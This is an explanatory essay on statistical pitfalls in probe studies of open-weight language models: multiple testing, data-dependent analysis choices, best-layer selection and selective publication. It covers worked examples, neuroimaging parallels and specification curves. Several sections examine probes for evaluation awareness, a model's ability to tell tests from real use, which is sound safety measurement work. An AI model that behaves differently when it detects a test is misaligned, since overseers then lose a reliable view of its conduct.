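# Multiple comparisons and analysis choices in series of probe studies on open-weight language models

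## How a series of probe studies produces false findings

A probe is a small classifier, or a direction, that a researcher fits to the numbers a language model computes internally, to test whether the model represents some concept, such as sentiment or grammaticality. Most probe studies use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. A pipeline is the fixed chain of example sentences, extraction code, probe and metric that a researcher uses to get a result from a model. A pipeline that works on one model runs on the next with little change, and researchers often publish the results one at a time, as separate web pages, posts or preprints. A series is a set of such studies that use the same or nearly the same pipeline on different models, concepts or layers. A researcher can run every study in a series competently, report each one accurately, and still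 publish many false findings, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### What a probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. A small model might have 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation, while some larger open-weight models have 80 layers.

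Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents sentiment. The researcher collects 400 short sentences, half positive ("The acting was superb.") and half negative ("The acting was dreadful."), runs each through the model, and saves the layer 12 activation vector h for the last token, the full stop. The researcher then fits a logistic regression on 300 of these vectors. This finds weights w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b tends to be high for positive sentences and low for negative ones. The fitted classifier is called a linear probe. Many researchers prefer it to a larger classifier because it can do little more than read out one direction in the activations, whereas a larger classifier might compute the sentiment itself.

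The other 100 sentences, 50 positive and 50 negative, test the probe. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The test sentences form 2,500 pairs of one positive and one negative sentence, and if the positive sentence scores higher in 2,250 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), which probes four models for signs of self-harm in social media posts, gives two reasons for preferring AUROC to accuracy: it does not depend on the cut-off for a "yes", and it is robust to unequal class sizes.

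*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. Deleting that direction removed 76% of the models' above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test, and deleting it only at commas accounted for a good part of the loss. This gives some reason to read activations at punctuation marks. The method has changed little since then. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also fits a logistic classifier at the last token, generally a punctuation mark, and uses six open-weight models from three families.

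### What the next model costs

A hub is a public site that hosts models and datasets for download. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. A repository can include a model card, which Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes as a Markdown file with metadata. The file is named README.md, and the hub displays it as the model's page. A card can also contain a whole probe study. rain1955 published a study of Google's Gemma-4-E4B this way in *emotion-vector-replication*.

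To run the sentiment study on a second model, the researcher only has to change the model's name in the script and pick a layer. The computation is 400 short passes through the model and one regression, which take minutes on suitable hardware. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that searching through variants becomes routine in behavioural experiments on AI agents because they are both cheap and flexible. In Vaccaro's comparison, experiments on people also leave the researcher many choices, but recruitment and payment make each extra variant expensive. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and metrics leave less to choose. Probe studies are both cheap and flexible, since the researcher chooses the sentences, the token, the layer and the classifier, and can try another combination within minutes.

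### Error rates for one test and for many

An AUROC should be judged against a null, which is a specified situation without the claimed effect, together with the distribution of results the pipeline gives in that situation. If the activations have no relation to the labels, the AUROC on 50 positive and 50 negative held-out sentences varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(101 / (12 × 50 × 50)), or about 0.058. Roughly one null run in twenty will reach 0.595 by chance.

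The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below a threshold α of 0.05, which in this example means an AUROC above about 0.595. A false positive is a significant result when the null is true, and a single test run as planned has probability α of producing one in that case. Power is the probability of a significant result when the effect is real, and it depends on the effect size and the sample size. With these 100 sentences, a probe whose true AUROC is 0.65 would give a significant result roughly 84% of the time.

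One error rate for a set of tests, called a family, is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. For m independent tests of true nulls at significance level α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^m. If a researcher probes twelve models for a concept that none of them represents, using independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive that could be published is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With twenty models, it is 64%.

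The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains in an appendix that controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive, while controlling the false discovery rate allows some as long as they remain a small share of the positive results. When every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal because any positive result is false.

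When all the nulls are true, the average number of false positives is m × α. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), a study of how models represent true statements, gives the standard example of about five false positives per 100 tests and corrects its own comparisons accordingly. This average holds even if the tests are dependent, but the 46% chance of at least one false positive applies only to independent tests. Studies in a series usually share their sentences, and a lucky draw of 100 test sentences can raise the scores of several related models at once. Such dependence usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but when false positives do occur, several tend to occur together and look like replications.

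### A series of 240 tests

Consider a researcher who tests 240 combinations of model and concept over a year. In 24 of them the model really does represent the concept, in the other 216 it does not, and each test has power 0.8 at α = 0.05. A significant result gets a model card; anything else stays on the researcher's disk. On average the year looks like this:

| | Significant, gets a card | Not significant, no card | Total |
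|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 19.2 | 4.8 | 24 |
| No effect | 10.8 | 205.2 | 216 |
| Total | 30 | 210 | 240 |

About 19 of the published findings are right and 11 are wrong, so 36% are false even though every one has a p-value below 0.05. This can happen without a mistake in any single study.

The calculation follows *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). R is the ratio of real effects to nulls among the things tested, here 24/216. The significance threshold is α, here 0.05, and β is the probability of missing a real effect, so power is 1 − β. The share of significant findings that are true is then (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α), which is 0.64 at power 0.8. A significant finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R exceeds α. At power 0.8, this requires more than one real effect for every sixteen nulls, or about 14 in 240. If power drops to 0.2, because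 the test sets are small or the effects faint, fewer than five real effects are expected to reach significance, along with the same 10.8 false ones, so 69% of the significant findings are false.

The example also shows that a p-value is not the probability that a result is a fluke. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) makes the common mistake of describing it as "the probability that a perceived result is actually the result of random variation". If that were right, no more than 5% of the thirty cards would be flukes. The p-value is calculated assuming the null is true, so it doesn't account for how many nulls the researcher tested or how plausible the concept was to begin with.

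A series of probe studies can produce false findings in three ways: the researcher runs many tests, chooses the analysis based on the data, or publishes only what worked. The 240-test example combines the first and the last. Distinguishing the three problems is useful because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Many tests

The simplest way to produce a false finding is to run many tests and report the best result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six training datasets, 480 probes in all, and kept the one with the highest AUROC for each dataset. If a researcher tested 480 true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, about 24 would come out significant. The paper reports the number of probes and validates the six selected ones further, which is a sound way to choose as long as the later test uses data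 that played no part in the selection.

More often, the selection is reported in a table column. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* trains a probe at every layer, averages the AUROC over five splits of the data, and reports the layer with the highest average. Because that figure is the largest of several noisy averages, one per layer, it tends to overstate what the chosen layer would score on new posts. The overstatement is slight for a strong signal, but for a null concept it can be enough to produce a finding. In the sentiment set-up, with 100 test sentences, the best of twelve independent null layers would average about 0.59, almost exactly the threshold for significance, while a layer fixed in advance would average 0.5. In practice the inflation is smaller, though not zero, because neighbouring layers carry similar information.

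### Forking paths

A researcher can also run exactly one test and still have a multiple-comparisons problem. This is the argument of Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. They compare four ways of arriving at a test statistic T from data y, writing φ for the analysis choices:

- The researcher has only one possible test, T(y).
- Several tests are possible and the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data, T(y; φ).
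- The researcher runs one test, but different data would have led to a different one, T(y; φ(y)).
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, T(y; φ_best(y)). This is fishing.

Gelman and Loken claim that much published work in psychology has the form T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of analysis, φ, depends on the data, y. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, including which analysis the researcher would have chosen. Researchers who truthfully deny fishing are therefore wrong to conclude from this that their p-values are sound. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests a deliberate search, so people who know they didn't search deliberately feel exempt.

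Suppose a researcher runs a probe study to test the hypothesis that a model represents sentiment. The researcher plots the projected activations, notices that the classes look better separated at the last token than in the average over all tokens, and runs one test, at the last token. Had the average looked better, the researcher would have tested that instead, with an equally good justification. If the two readouts are independent and the null is true, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%. This is the same rate as running both tests and reporting the better result. The researcher had the hypothesis from the start, but it corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and the researcher used the data to choose which one to test.

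Gelman and Loken concede that faulting a study for analyses nobody ran looks paradoxical, but answer that anyone who uses p-values already accepts reasoning about data that did not occur. They also say the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are large, and measurement error is low. This exception covers a good deal of probing. An AUROC of 0.90 on the 100 test sentences is almost seven standard deviations above chance, and no plausible number of analysis choices would produce that from pure noise, though it could still reflect sentence length or some other property that happens to differ between the two classes. The problem is more serious for scores like 0.61, for small test sets, and for claims about differences, such as the claim that one model represents a concept better than another.

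Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much defensible analysis choices change claims about circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections said to produce a behaviour. Following a plan fixed in advance, it tested combinations of seven kinds of analysis choice on one small model (GPT-2 small) and one task. Every option came from published code, so an analyst could have defended every setting in any combination. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a claim about how the model does the task, and two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim credited the early layers, and the second most common credited the late layers. The 73.2% is a rate of disagreement, not of false positives, and probes may well be less sensitive to analysis choices than circuits are.

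Ioannidis's model can be used to roughly estimate how such flexibility affects a series. Its term u is the share of analyses that would have come out negative but end up as findings because of choices in design, analysis or reporting. If u is 0.1 in the 240-test example, false positives rise from 10.8 to 31.3, while true positives barely increase. The share of wrong cards rises from 36% to 61%.

### Selective publication

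In the 240-test example, the researcher wrote no cards for 210 of the runs. If the researcher had reported all 240 results together, the false positives would still exist, but a reader could see that 30 results were significant, work out that about 12 would be expected by chance if there were no real effects, and discount the findings accordingly.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models classify chat transcripts as tests or real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance at p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two such results, so luck cannot account for most of the 24. Readers can check this because the paper also reports the 13 models that failed. If the 24 results had been published in separate model cards that didn't mention the other 13 models, they would have looked more convincing but been weaker evidence.

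Selecting which results to report can make an effect look as if it passed a robustness check. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number shifts later estimates toward it, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show the effect and truthfully report that it holds across three architectures. Similarly, a series of five probe cards on five models looks like one finding and four replications, but whether it is depends on how many models the author tried.

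Selection can also happen across researchers. Suppose three people independently run the 240 tests, and a finding circulates if any of them gets a significant result. By Ioannidis's formula for several teams, 56% of the circulating findings are then false, even if all three people are scrupulous.

### Why the number of tests disappears

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests were run, and publishing each model separately with its own card hides that number. A reader who searches the Hugging Face hub finds only the published cards, and a run that failed to reach significance has none. Hugging Face recommends that a card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, the training parameters and experimental information, the datasets and the evaluation results. A card can follow this recommendation without mentioning the other 239 tests in the series.

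Authors also lose track of how many tests they have run, because the runs stretch over months and several machines. When a probe comes out at 0.52, the author naturally suspects a bug, perhaps the wrong token position or a badly formatted prompt, so they change something, run it again, and remember the first attempt as debugging. They don't look for a bug when the result is 0.68. The forks are even harder to recover, because an analysis that the author would have run on different data leaves no log file. And because each card feels like a separate study, with its own model and question, the author may never think to count all 240 tests together.

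### How often it happens

The available evidence shows that probing methods can produce false findings, but no known survey has measured how often published findings from series of probe studies are false. The 36% follows from the assumed 24 real effects and power of 0.8, and the share in a real series could be much lower or higher.

*LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) tested a model on 100 sentences for each of five grammatical constructions. There was no further distinction to find within each set, but the model split the sentences anyway, and probing experiments would have confirmed the invented constructions as real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random, untrained parameters. Without correction for multiple comparisons, some of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05,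 and a simple probe scored above chance. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove the correlations.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closest to an audit. It used an automated evaluator to check the code and reports of interpretability projects, some of them by AI research agents. On average, 27.3% of its consistency checks and 60% of its execution-quality checks failed, and one project was missing the code for training its probes. Such failures make false findings harder to catch, but they do not measure how many findings were false. Reports by research agents may also be unrepresentative of what people post on a hub.

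## Listing the choices and tests behind each published result

A model card usually reports one AUROC for one claim. To judge that score, a reader needs to know how many other scores the researcher could have published in its place. Log files record only the analyses someone ran, so anyone reconstructing the alternatives has to start from the analysis choices. The researcher can do this far better than a reader, preferably while they still remember the reasons for each choice.

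### The choices, in order

The researcher first has to define the concept and decide how to label examples of it. "Sentiment" could mean the writer's attitude or the pleasantness of the events described, and the researcher could label neutral sentences as negative or exclude them.

The next choice to list is the stimuli, the example texts that stand for the concept. If the texts also differ in some other way, the probe may learn that difference instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote the user requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every prompt in a set of conversational test prompts.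 When the training data included both formats in both classes, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. But all the user requests came from one dataset, so the better probe may partly have learned to recognise the source.

Chat models are designed to take input in a template that marks who is speaking. A researcher can use the default template, write another or use none. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tried three templates on one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The AUROC varied substantially between templates, and the default gave the highest peaks.

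The researcher then picks a token to read, or averages over several. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes at several positions on four benchmarks. Just before the model begins its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. One position later, at the start of the reasoning, a different probe was best, with a median of 0.641. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485 over all four, so a researcher who had tried only that benchmark would have seen a much stronger result.

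The choice of layer usually offers the most options. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, each with between 12 and 48 layers, for word identity and grammatical form. The type of probe also affects the results. On grammatical form, the paper's linear classifiers were 90–100% accurate, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, were 65–90% accurate on the same activations. A linear probe also has a regularisation strength, which sets the penalty on large weights. With 300 training sentences and 2,048 numbers per activation, a probe with almost no penalty can fit its training labels perfectly even if those labels are meaningless.

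How the data are split into training and test sets also affects the score. Sentences that differ in only one word belong in the same set, or the probe is tested on near-copies of its training data. Training and testing on separate sources is cleaner. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that appear in none of the four test datasets. The choice of metric matters too, because AUROC, accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and recall) can rank models differently.

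The model can be base or chat-tuned, an earlier or later release, and full precision or quantised (stored with fewer bits per parameter). The last choice is which sentences, failed runs or whole models to exclude. Cleaning the data can have a large effect. For example, some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts accidentally contained answers, and removing these raised the share that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

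### Multiplying out an example

Take the sentiment study on a model with 32 layers, and allow only two or three options for every other choice:

| Choice | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | neutral sentences dropped, or counted as negative | 2 |
| Stimuli | hand-written sentences, or film reviews | 4 |
| Chat template | default, or none | 8 |
| Token | last token, average of all tokens, or the sentiment word | 24 |
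| Layer | any of 32 | 768 |
| Probe | weak or strong regularisation | 1,536 |
| Split | two random splits | 3,072 |
| Metric | AUROC or accuracy | 6,144 |
| Model version | full precision or 4-bit | 12,288 |
| Exclusions | none, or sentences over 30 tokens | 24,576 |

Nobody runs all 24,576 analyses, and correcting for that many tests would be wrong because most would give nearly the same result as similar analyses. The total is more useful as a bound. If all 24,576 were independent tests of a true null, each with 50 positive and 50 negative test items, the best AUROC would average about 0.73, well below 0.90. But a score of 0.64 can come from a much smaller search. Three token positions at 32 layers give 96 results, and the best of 96 independent null results averages 0.64.

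To reconstruct the count for a card, the researcher can record, for each of the ten rows, which options they ran, which they considered, and whether they had seen any results before choosing. A reader has less information but can compare the card with the author's others. If one study uses the last token and the next averages over all tokens, both options were open for both studies.

*LLM Guardrails Probing*, a card on the Hugging Face hub, has enough detail for a partial count of the choices and tests. It describes probes that detect unsafe content, trained at every layer of several models. The main table has five rows for models without safety tuning, with six test scores in each row. That makes 30 scores, each from a layer chosen out of a few dozen. Two of the five rows have nearly identical names, and both refer to Qwen3-4B-Base. The best layer is 36 in one row and 26 in the other. Their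 AUROCs on English test data are 0.877 and 0.888, but their precision-recall scores on Russian data are 0.746 and 0.851. The card doesn't explain the difference. Because it includes both rows, readers can see that something other than the choice of model changed the Russian score by about 0.1.

### The best layer out of many

The inflation from reporting the best layer grows with the number of layers. In the sentiment set-up, a null AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The largest of 12 independent normal draws averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.07 for 32 draws and 2.43 for 80. Multiplying these values by 0.058 and adding 0.5 gives the second column below. The third column gives the chance that the best layer passes 0.595, the significance threshold for a single test.

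| Layers | Average best AUROC, independent layers | Chance of passing 0.595 | Average best AUROC, layers in groups of four | Chance of passing 0.595 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.59 | 46% | 0.55 | 14% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 81% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 80 | 0.64 | 98% | 0.61 | 64% |

A model with more layers therefore looks better from noise alone. In a series comparing small and large models, this can be mistaken for an effect of scale, although larger models don't always have more layers. In Li and Subramani's list, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers.

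The last two columns roughly account for the similarity of neighbouring layers by treating every four layers as one. The 80-layer model still has an advantage. The correlation between layers varies by model and concept, so a researcher would have to measure it.

The researcher can fix this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting the score on another. For example, they might train on 200 of the 400 sentences, choose the layer on 100 and report the score on the last 100. If the model doesn't represent the concept, the reported score averages 0.5 however many layers there are. This only works if the researcher uses the last 100 sentences once. If they look at the final score, change the token position and run everything again, they are using those sentences to make choices as well as to report the score.

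Setting aside a selection set leaves fewer sentences for training. Cross-validation avoids some of that loss by rotating which part of the training data is used to score the probe. *LLM Guardrails Probing* describes choosing each layer this way and then reporting results on a separate test set. In all five rows, the chosen layer's cross-validation score was 0.002 to 0.018 higher than its test score on the same metric. Small gaps are expected with a strong signal, and ordinary differences between the two datasets may explain part of them. When there are too few items to split, a researcher can fix the layer in advance, publish the scores of all layers, or compare the best layer with the best layer in null runs, which is the idea behind the maximum-statistic correction.

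### Circular selection in neuroimaging

Brain researchers argued publicly about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to brain activity in many thousands of small volumes, called voxels. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, which is higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect relationship between the underlying quantities gives an expected correlation of only √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. Vul and colleagues blamed non-independent analysis, in which a researcher selects the voxels that correlate with a trait and then reports the correlation in those same voxels.

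Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised the same practice that year as "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences from them. In its example, a researcher finds no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons, splits them by baseline activity, and then finds that the quiet ones became more active. Choosing a layer by its test score and then reporting that score is the same mistake.

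Two replies to Vul and colleagues defend searching the whole brain as a test of whether an effect exists. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) describes the search as a valid, single-step way to find regions with reliable correlations. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, call the critique overstated and object to the demand that authors retract or restate results. Defending the search as a test doesn't make the correlation at the location it selects a fair estimate of the effect's size.

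Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mainly to the combination of small samples and strict significance thresholds. The same can happen with probes. Suppose the true AUROC at a layer is 0.60, and the researcher tests 32 layers and lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.05/32 to account for the number of tests. With 100 test sentences, a layer has to score about 0.67 to count as significant, so if this layer passes, its score is at least 0.07 too high. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes the surviving scores more inflated, so a fair estimate requires new data.

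A researcher can also avoid selecting at all. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory recall, analyses connections across the whole brain instead of only among the most active regions. Some of the most active regions were absent from the networks it found, so starting from them would have produced very different results. A probe study can do the equivalent by publishing the score at every layer.

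### Does evaluation awareness follow a power law?

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law across 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They suggested that this makes it possible to forecast the behaviour of larger models. Their claim is a useful test of whether best-layer selection matters in practice.

For each layer, they computed a direction from 203 contrasting prompts by subtracting the average activation for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts. They then scored that direction on 400 other prompts, from the Situational Awareness Dataset, by how far its AUROC was from 0.5. The main graph shows each model's highest score across layers, so they used the same 400 prompts to choose the layer and to report its score.

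With 200 prompts of each kind, a null AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.029. Measuring distance from 0.5 also gives credit to probes that rank the prompts the wrong way round, so chance variation in either direction raises the score. If the layers were independent, the largest distance across layers for a null concept would average about 0.061 in a model with 18 layers and 0.077 in one with 80, an increase of about a quarter from noise alone. This biases the result toward the claim, but by at most 0.016 on the AUROC scale.

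Scores on these prompts vary much more than that. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, ran nearly the same method on 11 models, also taking the best layer, and got AUROCs from 0.586 to 0.873. Best-layer selection is therefore unlikely to explain a strong trend by itself, and it matters most for models near chance. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.586. If its 46 layers had no signal and their scores were independent, the best layer would average 0.564 and would exceed 0.588 one time in twenty, so this score is weak evidence that the model represents the distinction at all.

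Manek found no simple power law within model families. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. Selection bias can't explain that fall, because it would favour the largest Gemma, which has the most layers. Most of Manek's models were not in the original graph, so the study tests the general claim rather than reanalysing that graph.

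The choice of models probably matters more here than the choice of layer. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its smaller models scored unusually high and didn't fit the other families, and they suggested that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. They published the Qwen results in an appendix, where awareness doesn't grow with size as they had hypothesised. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised this benchmark and found none, though the tests can't rule out broader exposure to writing about AI evaluation. Of the remaining families, only Gemma 3 appears at more than two named sizes, and its largest model was an outlier. This evidence doesn't establish the power law as a general rule.

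Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, also calls for caution. The position of the best layer is often less stable than its score, because when an early and a late layer are nearly tied, a tiny change in scores can switch which one is best. Choosing the best layer on half the prompts and checking it on the other half would show how stable it is.

### How much defensible choices change a result

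Vaccaro created the 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment by crossing nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. Vaccaro offered this as an illustration, not a finding about anchoring. Only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse the data. The other factors change the experiment, and models may really differ in how much they anchor. The whole range is therefore relevant to the claim that language models in general show anchoring, but much less relevant to a claim about one model.

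In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of analysis choices by giving 70 teams the same fMRI recordings of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using their usual methods, and to answer yes or no to each. All but one of the teams had published fMRI work, and no two used the same workflow.

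For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the 70 teams reported a significant result. For three others, only 5.7% did, or four teams each. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible 50%. Every hypothesis had at least four working pipelines that supported it, so a researcher who wanted a positive result could have found a respectable way to get one.

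The teams' underlying brain maps agreed better than their answers, and even teams with highly correlated maps reached different conclusions. A combined analysis of the maps found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Some disagreement came from error, as four teams had used models that did not properly separate the effect of potential gains from general activity during the task. For a series of probe studies, the agreement between maps suggests publishing the scores as well as whether each passed a threshold.

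Similar disagreement occurs in other fields. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a social science study, teams drew 89 conclusions from one dataset. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences. Agreement can be higher when effects are well established. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which covers 38 analyses of brain recordings made with light, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset.

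The closest evidence within AI interpretability comes from work on circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit searches on three models and three tasks. They resampled the input data with replacement 100 times to imitate drawing new samples. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 under resampling and about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Changing two settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced a circuit with an index of 0.086 against the reference circuit, although the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is above 0.8.

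Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, using common or rare words as input. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words worked about as well on common words, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. Two probes might likewise read out the same information with quite different weights. A researcher checking whether a result survives a change in the pipeline should therefore compare the claim on the card, such as whether a new set of sentences still gives an AUROC above 0.6.

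### Specification curves

A specification curve puts all these analyses in one graph. The researcher lists the defensible combinations of choices, runs every one, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid under the graph shows which options each result used. For the sentiment study, two sets of stimuli, two templates, three token positions and two regularisation strengths make 24 specifications. The researcher chooses the layer for each specification on separate data, because picking the best layer on the same data would inflate the results.

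The curve shows where the published score falls among the alternatives. If the card reports 0.66 and the median of the 24 scores is 0.53, the published result is unusually favourable. The grid can also show which choices produce the high scores. If all the scores above 0.60 come from film reviews rather than hand-written sentences, the finding depends on the stimuli, and the researcher can investigate that next. If the scores all lie between 0.63 and 0.68, the listed choices have little effect on the score.

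A flat curve can still support a wrong conclusion, because a flaw shared by all the specifications raises all their results. Devbunova's first probe classified more than 94% of the rewritten user requests as tests at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. A curve over those layers would have looked very robust, even though the probe was detecting benchmark format.

The method also treats every specification as equally good. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses brain maps from 55 of the 70 teams, explicitly assumes that all pipelines are correct. If a few are mistaken, as some teams' models were, they still count towards the median. Including ten trivial variants of one option gives that option ten times the weight.

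The share of significant specifications is not a p-value. The 24 analyses share a model and many sentences, so their false positives tend to occur together. The researcher has to rerun all 24 under a null, for instance with shuffled labels, to find out how often chance produces a curve like the observed one.

The author decides what goes on the list and, after seeing the results, can leave out the options that failed. Vaccaro's registration template addresses this by having researchers define the full set of options in advance and report all of them. Even a complete curve for one card covers only one model and one concept, so it leaves out any unpublished runs on other models.

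## Deciding which results to correct together

A correction for multiple tests depends on how many tests are in the family, so the researcher first has to decide which tests belong to it. On a hub, the researcher also chooses how to divide results into cards, and could report the same 240 tests on one card or on 240. The researcher therefore needs to define the family by something other than the card, and readers need a way to judge that definition.

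### Four possible families

Suppose the 240 tests cover 12 concepts in 20 models, with one test for each combination. The researcher could treat each card as its own family, group all the tests of one concept, group everything from the pipeline, or count every test that anyone has run on the same model. The table shows the effect of each choice under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. As before, each test uses 50 positive and 50 negative sentences.

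| Family | Tests | Lowest significant AUROC | Chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card | 1 | 0.60 | 84% |
| One concept, all models | 20 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Everything from one pipeline | 240 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Everything on one model, by anyone | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A one-card family only protects against searches within the card. If a researcher tries three token positions and reports the best, for example, the family has three tests. Grouping the tests of one concept also protects against trying 20 models and publishing the few that worked, but it doesn't correct for the choice of concept. If no model represents any of the 12 concepts and the tests are independent, the researcher still has about a 45% chance of at least one false positive. Correcting over the whole pipeline covers the choice of both model and concept.

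Correcting for everyone's tests would protect against selection across researchers, but nobody can count them all. The practical remedy is to repeat any striking result on new sentences.

Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that researchers correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results more because of their small p-values. The family is then every test they would have emphasized if its p-value had been small. For example, a study of seven vitamins and mortality needs a correction if its title names the two significant vitamins, but not if it reports that two out of seven were significant. In a planned animal experiment with 96 comparisons, this rule leaves only eight to correct for, partly because one of the two treatments is already known to work. In a probe series, the family would likewise exclude a probe for a grammatical property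 that the model is known to represent, which the researcher runs to test the extraction code.

If only significant runs get a card, the p-values determine which results readers see, so all 240 tests belong to one family. This goes slightly beyond what Hoffmann and colleagues claim. They mention that authors could game the rule by splitting a study into several papers, and leave that case to future work. Their reasoning still applies here, because a result without a card gets no emphasis.

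Under this rule, a researcher who publishes all 240 results with equal emphasis doesn't have to correct them. But they can't also announce that one model represents a concept, because that emphasizes one result over the others. Readers may single out a result anyway, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest reporting adjusted p-values alongside the raw ones.

Medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group raise a similar problem. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes the disagreement. One view is that no correction is necessary, because nobody would correct if each treatment had its own trial. A more refined view is that researchers should correct for several doses of the same treatment but not for distinct treatments. Four sizes of one model probed for sentiment are like four doses, while sentiment and grammaticality are like distinct treatments.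 This analogy supports correcting within each concept, provided the researcher reports every concept.

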